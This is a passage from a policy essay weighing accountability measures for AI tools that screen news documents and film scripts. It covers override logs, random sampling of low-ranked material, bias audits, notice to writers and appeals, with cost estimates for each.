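Naming a decision-maker takes almost no effort, and newspapers and studios already do it in some form. There is little evidence that it improves decisions. It may even be unfair to name an editor who approved the final story but had no control over the software that chose the sources. If a company uses a filter, it should name whoever set the cutoff, because that person decided how much material would go unread.

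Overrides are also easy to log, since software can record each click. Suppose one editor rejects 12 of 100 suggestions and another rejects none. The second editor may be accepting everything without checking, or may have received better suggestions. The newsroom could find out by assigning suggestions to the two editors at random. Letting editors override without giving a reason, as *The Globe and Mail* does, makes it easier for them to use their judgement but leaves the newsroom less to learn from afterwards. A log could record the override and make the reason optional.

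Logs become far more useful if they include a random sample of what the software ranked low. Suppose a newsroom receives 12,000 documents a month and reporters look at the top 1,000. An editor who spent two minutes on each of 200 documents from the other 11,000 would need six hours and 40 minutes. If four of them deserved a story, the newsroom would be missing about 220 such documents a month, with a plausible range of 60 to 550. Even this imprecise estimate would be enough to show that the cutoff is too high. The same check would take a studio much longer, because one analyst would need most of a year to read 200 scripts.

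Studios have another reason to dislike logs. Many refuse to open unsolicited scripts because a writer might later accuse them of stealing an idea, and a record that a studio's software had read the script would help the writer show that the studio had access to it. A studio takes on this legal risk when it lets software read the scripts, and deleting the records would only hide the risk.

Outside audits are the best way to find bias against certain names, outlets or dialects. The uploads for a small paired audit would cost a few thousand dollars, plus the auditor's time, and a buyer would need to repeat the audit whenever the supplier changed the model. New York City's experience suggests that a legal duty to publish audits may not produce many. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers there and found only 18 published audits. Some of the others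 may not have used tools covered by the law, but employers have considerable freedom to decide whether theirs are covered.

Notifying writers is easy, but it would achieve little unless they also received the coverage. Companies worried about long arguments over taste could limit writers' replies to errors of fact. Article 72 already requires companies to tell writers when they supply AI-written material as the basis for a script, so they need notice procedures anyway. Extending notice to coverage would mostly mean applying those procedures to more material.

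An appeal is the strongest remedy, because a person would read the script again, but it would also cost the most. Suppose software rejects 1,800 of the 2,000 scripts a company receives in a year, and one in five of those writers appeals. Analysts would have to read 360 scripts, which would take one person about a year and a half, compared with nearly nine years for all 2,000. The company could reduce this work further by allowing appeals only when the coverage contained a factual error, but writers whose scripts the software described correctly but undervalued would then have no remedy.

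Neither of the writers' agreements provides for such an appeal. A company could try appeals for a few months before committing to them. It should give the second reader the script without the AI's verdict, so that the verdict does not influence the reader's own. It should also have the same readers assess some rejected scripts whose writers did not appeal. Writers with agents and more confidence may be more likely to challenge a rejection, so reviewing only the scripts whose writers appeal could give the best-connected writers a second chance that others do not get.
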